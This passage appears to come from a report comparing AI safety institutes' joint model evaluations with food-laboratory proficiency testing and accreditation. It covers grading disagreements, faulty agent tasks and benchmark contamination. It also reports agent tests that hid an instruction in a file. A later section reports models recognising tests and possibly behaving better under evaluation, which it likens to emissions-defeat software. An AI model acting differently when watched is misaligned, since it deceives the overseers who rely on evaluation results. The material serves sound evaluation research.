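The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The US institute spent extra time on detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, the model scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the UK's. The US institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

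The institutes came away with two practical ideas: to register their experimental plans in advance, and to agree on how to report negative results.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which checked whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

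Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones, using the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. The teams judged repeated runs in a few languages consistent enough to base the results on a single run per language. Another language model graded each response, and people at the participating institutes checked its grades.

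On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against trick prompts. The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). It most often misjudged responses that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

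The human grades were not a perfect standard either. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Unlike the amount of toxin in a tin of peanut butter, the correct answer could also depend on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

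### July 2025: agents

The Network published its third exercise in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on hacking.

To test agents for fraud and leaks, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models. Some tasks were explicit requests for something harmful, while others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as an instruction hidden in a file. A larger, closed model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and a smaller, open-weight one in about 23%. The Canadian team warned that some of the Farsi results looked safe only because agents that started on the harmful task could not work the tools.

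Two language models graded the agents' behaviour. Human graders disagreed with the larger model in 15% to 36% of cases and with the smaller one in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. In some cases, the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed the agent in these cases, but the models sometimes passed it because it had not finished the task.

The hacking tests used two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran them, and Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse the results. There were 40 professional-level tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. The standard conditions were ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. The institutes then changed one condition at a time:

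- **Temperature.** Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. It tried many more different commands and solved fewer tasks. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because other settings already limited the randomness of its output.
- **Token budget.** Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts at the standard limit, but largely by repeating itself.
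- **Attempts.** Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.
- **Tools.** Taking away either of the agents' two main tools had no significant effect on success. Agents found simple ways round the loss, such as running Python from the command line. This was expensive, though. Without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and Model F 120 times as many.
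- **Prompts.** Extra instructions on how to reason did not help. Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode attempts with the plain prompt and about 62% with either alternative.

The benchmark affected the success rate far more than any of these settings did. With the plain prompt, Model E's success rate was 67.5% on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. The token result no longer holds for newer models.

In Seah and colleagues' account, the statistical analysis and the detailed results both show that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, which summarises the work for a wider audience, contains the same mistake.

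The most important figure for comparing institutes is how often a model solved a task in some attempts and failed it in others. This happened on 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks (57%) for Model F and on 39 (49%) for Model E. The assumption of 50 uncertain tasks in the constructed example is therefore realistic, although many of the real tasks would have had odds better or worse than even. If an institute had run each task only once, its score would have depended a good deal on luck.

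The test environments were also faulty. A search of the logs for typical error messages found signs of this in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file it needed from the internet, and both models failed all ten times. An automated scan found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but in very few of the easy ones. Some tasks may have been hard mainly because part of the environment was missing, though Seah and colleagues believe a more capable model could have found another way to solve them.

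A proficiency test would not necessarily catch such faults. If the organiser sends every institute the same broken task, they will all fail it and their results will agree. The organiser has to check the tasks first, as the Joint Research Centre checked its sachets.

### 2026: Singapore and Korea

The best evidence on how well two institutes agree about agents comes from a smaller project, a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the test, which examined whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with a partner company and send round a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the assistant's own company may sue the partner, and the partner's staff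 must not find this out.

Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. They used the same three models, labelled A, B and C (the labels are not those of the July 2025 exercise), and ran each scenario ten times per model. The scoring criteria and the grading model were also the same, but each institute built its own test software. The number of runs in which the agent met every criterion for correct work, out of 60, was:

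| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 23 | 25 |
| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 30 | 26 |
| Korea | A | 40 | 42 |
| Korea | B | 41 | 40 |
| Korea | C | 34 | 30 |

Five of the six pairs of counts are within four runs of each other. This agreement looks better than Baek and colleagues suggested when they concluded that the differences between the institutes' scores showed how difficult it is to reproduce results with independently built software. The published percentages differ more than the counts, partly because Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its step limit, while none of Korea's runs hit its limit. For Model C on the Korean scenarios, counts of 34 and 30 became 65% and 50%.

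The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where Singapore counted 35 fully correct runs and Korea counted 21. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in a hundred, but one such gap is not conclusive because there were six comparisons. Nobody can tell from the figures which institute was closer to the truth, because there was no assigned value.

Similar totals can also hide different failures. On the Korean scenarios, Model C often broke down in Korea's tests before it could have leaked anything, so graders could not judge 19% of the safety criteria, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's tests.

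Automated grading worked much better than in 2025. In a sample of the runs, human graders agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of Singapore's criteria and 95.6% of Korea's. The criteria were narrow and factual. For example, graders checked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it contained sensitive information. The disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one case, an agent read only the titles of some reports and so never saw the secrets inside. The grading model counted this as safe handling, while the human grader thought the agent's discretion had not been tested.

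### Proficiency tests or studies of method?

None of the four exercises was a proficiency test as defined in ISO/IEC 17043, and the organisers did not present them as such. According to the UK AI Security Institute's account of the July 2025 exercise, the main aim was to understand problems of method, and the designs of the exercises support this.

The November 2024 pilot comes closest to a proficiency test in its effect, because the GSM8K comparison revealed a fault and Singapore's score changed. But the institutes knew which model they had, met every week, and compared logs before they settled on their results, which would be collusion in a food-testing round. They also had no σ, and so no rule for deciding whether a six-point difference was acceptable. On SQuAD2.0 they varied the prompts on purpose, so the spread in their scores is not evidence of a mistake.

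In February 2025, Singapore produced most of the results, and Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language. The human grades are hard to compare because different institutes graded different languages. The 18.9% disagreement in Japanese could mean that the automated grader understood Japanese poorly or that the Japanese annotators were strict. To find out which, several institutes would have to grade the same responses. In July 2025, Australia, Japan and Korea did check Singapore's English grades.

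In the hacking tests of July 2025, the UK, the EU and Australia ran a common baseline to make sure that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings. Dividing the work this way is efficient for studying settings, but the published results are broken down by model and benchmark, not by institute. Publishing each institute's baseline results separately would have required no extra tests and would have shown how closely the institutes agreed under identical conditions.

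In the Singapore–Korea test, two institutes measured the same thing independently, as a proficiency test requires. But they treated the differences between their systems as part of the design, and neither institute can be scored with only two participants and no assigned value.

It made sense to study methods before holding a proficiency test, because nobody knew how many attempts to run or whether the tasks worked. The institutes now know enough to hold a simple test. The organiser would choose a frozen model, repair the tasks, set σ, collect the results by a deadline, and allow no discussion before then.

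### Are there enough institutes?

The Network has ten members, but only three ran the hacking tests and only two took part in the 2026 study. Critics could object that the consensus among so few participants would mean very little.

Random error makes a consensus value uncertain by about 1.25 times the typical scatter of the results, divided by the square root of the number of participants. In the constructed example, the scatter is about 2.2 points when measured with an estimate that resists outliers, which limits the effect of institute G. The uncertainty is 1.25 × 2.2 / √8, or about 1.0. This is below the limit of 0.3σ, or 1.5, so the organiser can ignore it. With three institutes, the uncertainty would be 1.6, just over the limit, and the organiser could allow for it as the Joint Research Centre did for milk.

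Errors that participants share, such as a common weakness in elicitation, are a more serious problem, and adding participants may not help. For example, 15 of the 21 egg results came from two kits made by the same company.

The remedy is to get the assigned value from a source other than the participants. For AI, this could be a certified score for the frozen model, measured under a written procedure. With such a value, it is possible to tell which participant is wrong even in a round with only two. The certifier may also make a mistake, so a second laboratory should repeat the measurement before the round begins.

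Organisers can also invite more participants. In 2025, 49 laboratories from 33 countries, six of them outside the EU, took part in a salmonella round on linseed (RIVM's *EURL-Salmonella gecombineerd ringonderzoek voedsel-diervoerder 2025*). Companies, universities and nonprofit groups that test AI could join the institutes' rounds. Sending several frozen models in each round would also help, because an institute that scores low on all of them probably has a fault in its set-up.

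### The institute that elicits best

A proficiency test rewards laboratories for agreeing with each other, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities are trying to find the most a model can do. Suppose institute G had scored 78 instead of 45 because its engineers had built a better scaffold. The median would be 62.5 and G's z-score +3.1, so the organiser would mark the best institute in the group as unsatisfactory. That might lead its staff to put in less effort.

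The cookie results show that this danger is real. Two laboratories got egg results of about 7 milligrams per kilogram, by far the closest to the reference value of 10. If the consensus of 3 had been the assigned value, with σ at 25% of that, each would have had a z-score of about +5. The same could have happened with SQuAD2.0. If the median of 77.5 had been the assigned value and σ had been 2.5, the American institute, which put the most work into its prompts, would have had a z-score of +2.1, which counts as questionable, while the British institute, which had the lowest result, would have passed with −1.7.

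An organiser can avoid much of this by scoring fixed-condition results and best-effort results in separate exercises. Under fixed conditions, a high result is as suspicious as a low one, since both mean that someone departed from the procedure. For best-effort results, the organiser should use the highest verified result as the standard, not the median.

Such a check is easier for hacking tests than for egg protein tests. A high egg protein reading could be an error, but a model that submits the correct hidden flag has either solved the task or obtained the answer illegitimately, for instance by finding it online. The organiser can read the transcript to find out which, and can rerun the winning scaffold.

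If G's 78 holds up, it becomes the assigned value for the best-effort exercise. With σ still at 5, the other seven institutes would have z-scores between −2.8 and −4.0, and all would need to follow up. Each would have told its government that the model could do less than it can, so follow-up is justified even if it seems harsh on institutes that made no mistake in the ordinary sense. They would see from G's scaffold what they had missed.

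## Why AI tests lose their validity

An AI test may stop measuring what it once did, so eight institutes could run the same test on the same frozen model, get scores within a point of each other, and all be wrong. AI tests often become outdated within a year or two, while a good test for aflatoxin can last for decades. Questions leak into training data, and eventually the best models all score near the maximum. A high score may then reflect something other than the intended ability. Models can also distinguish tests from real use.

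### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) demonstrates this directly. The researchers studied base models, which have had only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they receive. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of this was in the prompt.

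A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, the mathematics test that three institutes used for their joint pilot in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

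The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The leaks may have inflated its score by less than 16.6 points, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It may also have learned from questions that it can't reproduce word for word, which the method doesn't detect.

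Agent benchmarks leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with hidden grading rules, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks but the instructions never mention. When the model did the tasks normally, an automatic judge found signs of such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

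Contamination matters less for rankings if all the models are similarly contaminated. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But these were older models, from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that contamination is not always so even. A government that requires safeguards above a certain score also needs accurate scores, not just an accurate ranking.

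Xiao and Cheng checked their method on models that other researchers had contaminated in known ways, which is a good use of a reference material. Models trained on the test questions did about 19 percentage points better on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. The subtraction is essential because, on one benchmark, paraphrasing made the questions harder and lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. Models trained on the paraphrases themselves went undetected until the researchers compared their scores with those on newly written questions.

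### What secrecy costs

The best remedy is therefore to use new questions and keep them private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the ministry that runs Canada's institute, recommends keeping part of every test set private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. It warns that the private part has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

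In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps all its test data secret. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers submit models. The first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). The programme began with results from one model, but in its road map NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tests and a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. AITE's secret datasets are the closest thing yet to a reference laboratory's stock of unlabelled samples. But participation is voluntary, and none of the first three tasks concerns a dangerous capability.

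Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find bad questions, and a test can have many of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark that had 251 groups of questions left after its developers tested them on people. The developers then audited these groups and threw out 115, or 46%, for faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. If the developers of a secret test are less careful, nobody outside can correct them.

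A secret test can also leak when it is used. When an institute tests a model on a company's servers, it sends the company its questions. To keep them secret, the institute has to run the model on its own machines or trust the company not to keep the logs.

There are some reasonable compromises. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions, chosen to rank models almost as the full set does. ISED suggests sharing sensitive material with trusted bodies, so a second institute could audit the private questions. An institute could also publish questions it no longer uses, which would at least let outsiders check old results. Even perfect secrecy doesn't make a test representative, though, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

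### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A chemist whose instrument is overloaded can dilute the sample and measure again, but evaluators have no equivalent way to bring a model back within a benchmark's range.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their index is:

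S = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5) / SE

Here s1 and s5 are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the error. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 92% and 90%. The ordinary standard error is 0.4 points, so R is about 5 and S is nearly zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating their results. The benchmark then counts as having 100 questions, the standard error rises to 4 points, and S is 0.78, which they class as high.

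The finding that about half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice. When the real number of questions was used, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although their ranking by saturation changed little. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is also partly a result of the formula. Private test sets did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private sets.

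Contamination makes saturation worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to leak, so most of what a benchmark can still reveal comes from a few hard ones. If the top models all solve 180 of 200 questions, the comparison between them depends on the other 20. If a model solves half of those, its score on them has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Writing harder questions, the obvious remedy, breaks the series of results. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of METR's time-horizon test, using seven systems that had results on both. If one system's horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series would see progress speed up partly because the test had changed. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change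 in scale would take about 23 to 31 systems with results on both versions, so an institute should test a few dozen models on both before it retires the old one.

### What an average hides

A high score can also hide unreliability. Humanity's First Exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions, which are easy for most people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times.

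The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on every try would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The real models did better than that because they failed some questions repeatedly and nearly always got the rest right. The strict measure also separates models that look similar on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be correct.

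These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development. People scored 91% on a sample of the final questions, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 tries.

The figure an institute should report depends on the harm it is worried about. A hospital needs a model that is right every time, whereas an attacker who can try 16 times needs to succeed only once. If a safeguard has a 97% chance of blocking each attempt, independent of the others, the attacker has a 39% chance of getting at least one of the 16 through.

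### Measuring the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency it is meant to measure. A coding benchmark loses this validity when high scores come from familiarity with its tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two coding agents on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on altered versions of the same tasks. The alterations were often small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. On the altered tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. This suggests that the original scores partly measured familiarity with the tasks. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison model that hadn't seen the original tasks, since the alterations may have made the tasks harder for any model.

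Safeguards can also prevent a test from measuring a model's full capabilities. When the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the published score combined the results of two models (*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*). Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both sets describe the product that customers get, but not what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

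Costa advises defining the ability in advance and measuring it with more than one instrument. But independent instruments are scarce. 52 of the 71 quantitative results on AI progress in Costa's collection came from a single METR programme.

### Models that recognise a test

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. If a model behaves better in tests than with real users, the results will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the figure.

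*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did best, and the newest in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, so today's models may well do better.

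This experiment shows what models can do when asked but, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, not whether a model recognised the test while working on it. Evaluators therefore also count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition.

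How often models show signs of recognising a test varies a lot with the model and the test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Written remarks don't capture every case, and Anthropic said the same month that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognised a test. Researchers can instead look for this recognition in a model's internal activity. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings in *Evaluation Awareness*, they found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

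The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of being tested, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). For Sonnet 5, the company reported only modest effects. An institute therefore can't apply a correction for this effect from one model to another. It can't even be sure whether recognition improves or worsens behaviour, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a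 simulation has real consequences.

Some evaluators have already withheld results for this reason. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses so often mentioned that it was in a test. The company wrote of the model's behaviour in those scenarios, "We do not trust it to be representative" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model because it appeared to recognise the test (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

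One remedy is to build tests from real conversations, which public institutes mostly lack but developers have. Another is to adjust the model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were in real use. Researchers have made this work on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Outside evaluators usually can't do it with a closed model because they lack access to its internals. At a minimum, an institute can measure how recognisable its test is and publish that figure with the results, as Li and colleagues recommend.

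### Melamine, mutations and diesel engines

Food and veterinary tests fail in some of these ways too. In 2008 Chinese dairies judged milk by its protein content, using a test that measures nitrogen and multiplies the result by 6.38. Suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. The test counts each gram of melamine as more than four grams of protein, so adding about 1.2 grams per kilogram makes milk with 2.5% protein test at 3.0%. Around 300,000 babies fell ill and at least six died.

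This was a failure of construct validity that people exploited on purpose. Laboratories began testing for melamine with mass spectrometry, and authorities set limits for it, but a test for melamine does not detect other adulterants. A more general solution is to separate the protein from the rest of the milk with acid and measure only the nitrogen in the protein, since melamine stays in the liquid. AI evaluators can likewise search for known leaks or redesign the test so that memorised answers no longer help.

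Tests for viruses can stop working without anyone intending it. A PCR test works only if its probes match the virus's genetic sequence, so a mutation in the wrong place can cause a false negative. In late 2020, a widely used coronavirus test targeted three genes. The Alpha variant was missing six letters of genetic code in the part of one gene that the test targeted, so the test failed to detect that gene but still detected the other two. Laboratories noticed the pattern and used it to track the variant. They also compare new virus sequences with their probes and redesign the probes when necessary. AI institutes could likewise measure one ability with several different tests and investigate when the results diverge.

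Other laboratory tests also go out of date and attract cheating, so laboratories' remedies partly apply to AI tests. But an AI model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a contaminant such as melamine gives the same reading whoever is testing for it. The organiser of a laboratory proficiency test only has to hide the answer from the technicians, while an AI evaluator also has to keep the model from recognising the test.

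Even this has a precedent outside food control. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then turned on the full pollution controls. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could find it and a court could assign blame. But a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone planning it, and then there is no such code to find.

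### Which tests can laboratories standardise?

The types of evaluation below are listed from easiest to hardest to standardise. For the first three, a reference laboratory could issue a full written method with error figures. For the others, it could for now set rules for running and reporting a study, but could not promise that two laboratories would get the same result.

1. Fixed questions. Laboratories can copy them exactly and mark them against a key, so a collaborative trial would be straightforward. They also leak and saturate most easily, so the laboratory would need a steady supply of new ones.

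2. Refusal tests. The prompts are as easy to copy, but the replies are harder to mark. Automatic judges often disagreed with people in the Network's joint tests, and Costa cites evidence that the same replies get different scores when the judging model changes. A laboratory can fix the judge and write narrow criteria. It can't settle what counts as harmful in every country, and it has to keep adding new tricks as attackers invent them.

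3. Agent tasks. Success is often easier to check than a refusal, but there are many more conditions to fix, from the scaffold to the computer environment. Laboratories can standardise the fixed-condition score but not the best-effort one.

4. Human uplift studies. Medicine offers a well-tested design, in which researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model and decide in advance how to measure success. The difficulty is repeating the study. If 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers in another country may have different skills, and a newer model may be out before a second laboratory finishes.

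5. Propensity tests. Laboratories can copy a scenario that tempts a model to deceive or sabotage, but the more widely they use it, the more likely it is to end up in training data and become recognisable. Varying the scenario helps to prevent this but makes the results harder to compare. The behaviour may also be so rare that two careful laboratories get different counts by chance.

6. Open-ended red-teaming. Its value comes from specialists trying things that no protocol lists. A laboratory can fix the team's hours, its access to the model and the form of the report, but not its ideas. If two teams find different weaknesses, neither has made a mistake, and the developer needs to fix both sets. Comparison is also difficult because, as ISED notes, a full public account of successful attacks would amount to instructions for attackers.

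## Accreditation of testing laboratories

A customs officer who receives a test report on a batch of peanuts cannot practically visit the laboratory that wrote it. The officer relies on an accreditor, an outside body whose assessors have visited the laboratory and confirmed that it can perform that particular test competently.

Accreditation is easy to confuse with certification and designation. Accreditors assess laboratories and certifiers, and certifiers vouch for products, processes, people or companies. A public authority designates a laboratory by giving it an official role. A private laboratory accredited for avian influenza tests can still play no part in the response to an outbreak if no ministry has designated it.

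### Working backwards from a test report

Accreditors assess testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, they look at the laboratory's management system and its technical competence, which includes staff, methods, equipment, traceability and the validity of results.

In practice, assessors often pick a few finished reports and work backwards. Suppose a food laboratory reported 2.2 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 per kilogram of peanuts, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The assessors might ask:

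- Who ran the test, and who last checked that this person could do it?
- How did the laboratory validate the method, or show that it can make a standard method perform as it should?
- When did someone last calibrate the balance, and against what?
- Do the records include the raw readings, so that another chemist could recalculate the result?
- What were the laboratory's recent z-scores for aflatoxin, and what did staff do about the bad ones?
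- Could anyone who gains from the result put pressure on the people who produce it?

The assessors would also ask how the laboratory accounts for the uncertainty when it decides whether a batch passes. The legal limit is 2.0, but peanuts that meet it could have produced this batch's reading of 2.2. A laboratory might fail every batch that reads above 2.0, or only those still above 2.0 after it subtracts the uncertainty. This batch fails under the first rule and passes under the second, so staff have to choose the rule before they see the result. Finally, the assessors would watch someone run the test.

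The same exercise would work in an AI laboratory. If the laboratory reported that a model solved 30% of its hacking tasks, assessors could ask for the model file's checksum, the scaffold version, the token limit and the transcripts, and then recount the successes. Such checks might have caught many of the faults in published AI results, such as the missing settings that Reuel and colleagues counted or the misnamed file in the Network's agent tests.

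Assessors would have to look closely at any language model the laboratory uses as a grader. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), by the British and German national accreditors UKAS and DAkkS, covers this by interpreting existing requirements without adding new ones. An accredited body has to tell its accreditor when it starts using AI and validate any AI system it uses in an evaluation. It must not leave the final decision on conformity to AI. A grading model could therefore count successes, but a person would have to decide whether a tested model that succeeds in 41% of attempts has crossed a government's 40% threshold.

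### A list of named tests

Accreditation covers specific tests, which the accreditor lists in a published scope. The schedule that Standards Malaysia (2026) issued to one software-testing laboratory runs to 20 pages and gives the kind of product, the properties the laboratory tests and the standard or technique it uses. The laboratory may run other tests, but it can't present their results as accredited.

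An entry for an AI laboratory might read "open-weight language models; share of 100 listed hacking tasks solved; written procedure with one named scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per attempt". This would confirm that the laboratory can measure that share, but it would not be evidence that the model is safe or that an attacker with a better scaffold couldn't get it to solve more tasks.

With a fixed scope, the laboratory would need its accreditor's approval before it raised the limit to 50 million tokens. Article 37 of the EU's Official Controls Regulation allows official laboratories to have a flexible scope instead, which can include modified versions of accredited methods, and new methods, on the basis of the laboratory's own validation. The accreditor can examine that validation at a later visit and does not have to assess each change before the laboratory uses it.

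To change the token limit under a flexible scope, staff might run several frozen models at the old and new limits and record how the scores and their scatter change. A named person would then approve the new procedure and add it to the laboratory's list of current methods.

### Who checks the accreditors

National accreditors check one another. A team of assessors from other countries visits an accreditor, reads its files and watches its staff assess a laboratory. The team judges the accreditor against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. In the Asia-Pacific region, a separate panel then reviews the team's report, according to the regional accreditation body, APAC (2026). Peers evaluate the regional bodies too, so no accreditor is above all the others.

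An accreditor that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditation programmes as equivalent. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum, which dealt mainly with certifiers, each ran a worldwide arrangement. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) began to replace both on 1 January 2026. It had 159 members by October 2025, according to ILAC, and in April 2026 it shortened its name to Global ACI (2026).

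UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but DAkkS (2026) points out that countries recognise one another's results only if a law or a contract refers to the arrangement. DAkkS attended the new organisation's April meeting as an observer. It had said it intended to join, but the decision rested with Germany's economics ministry and depended on changes to the organisation's statutes.

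If accreditors covered AI tests, mutual recognition could allow a Canadian regulator to accept a Singaporean laboratory's report on a model without repeating the work, provided Canadian rules allowed it. That would save laboratories and developers time. But mutual recognition only means that both countries' accreditors apply the same standard of competence. A proficiency test would be needed to check whether laboratories in the two countries would get the same score.

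### The duty in European food law

EU law makes accreditation compulsory for most official food and veterinary testing. Under Article 37, authorities may designate a laboratory as official only if it has the necessary expertise, equipment and staff, works impartially and can deliver results on time. It must also hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from a national accreditor, with a scope that includes the methods it must use for official testing. EU reference laboratories need accreditation to the same standard.

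The exceptions are useful for thinking about AI, because they show what legislators will accept in its place:

- Some laboratories do nothing but look for *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm, in meat. Under Article 40 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, they don't need accreditation if they use only the prescribed methods, work under supervision and do well in regular proficiency tests.
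- In plant health, a laboratory can use a method outside its accreditation if it holds accreditation for at least one method on a pest from the same group, such as nematodes or bacteria. A 2021 regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, provides for this.
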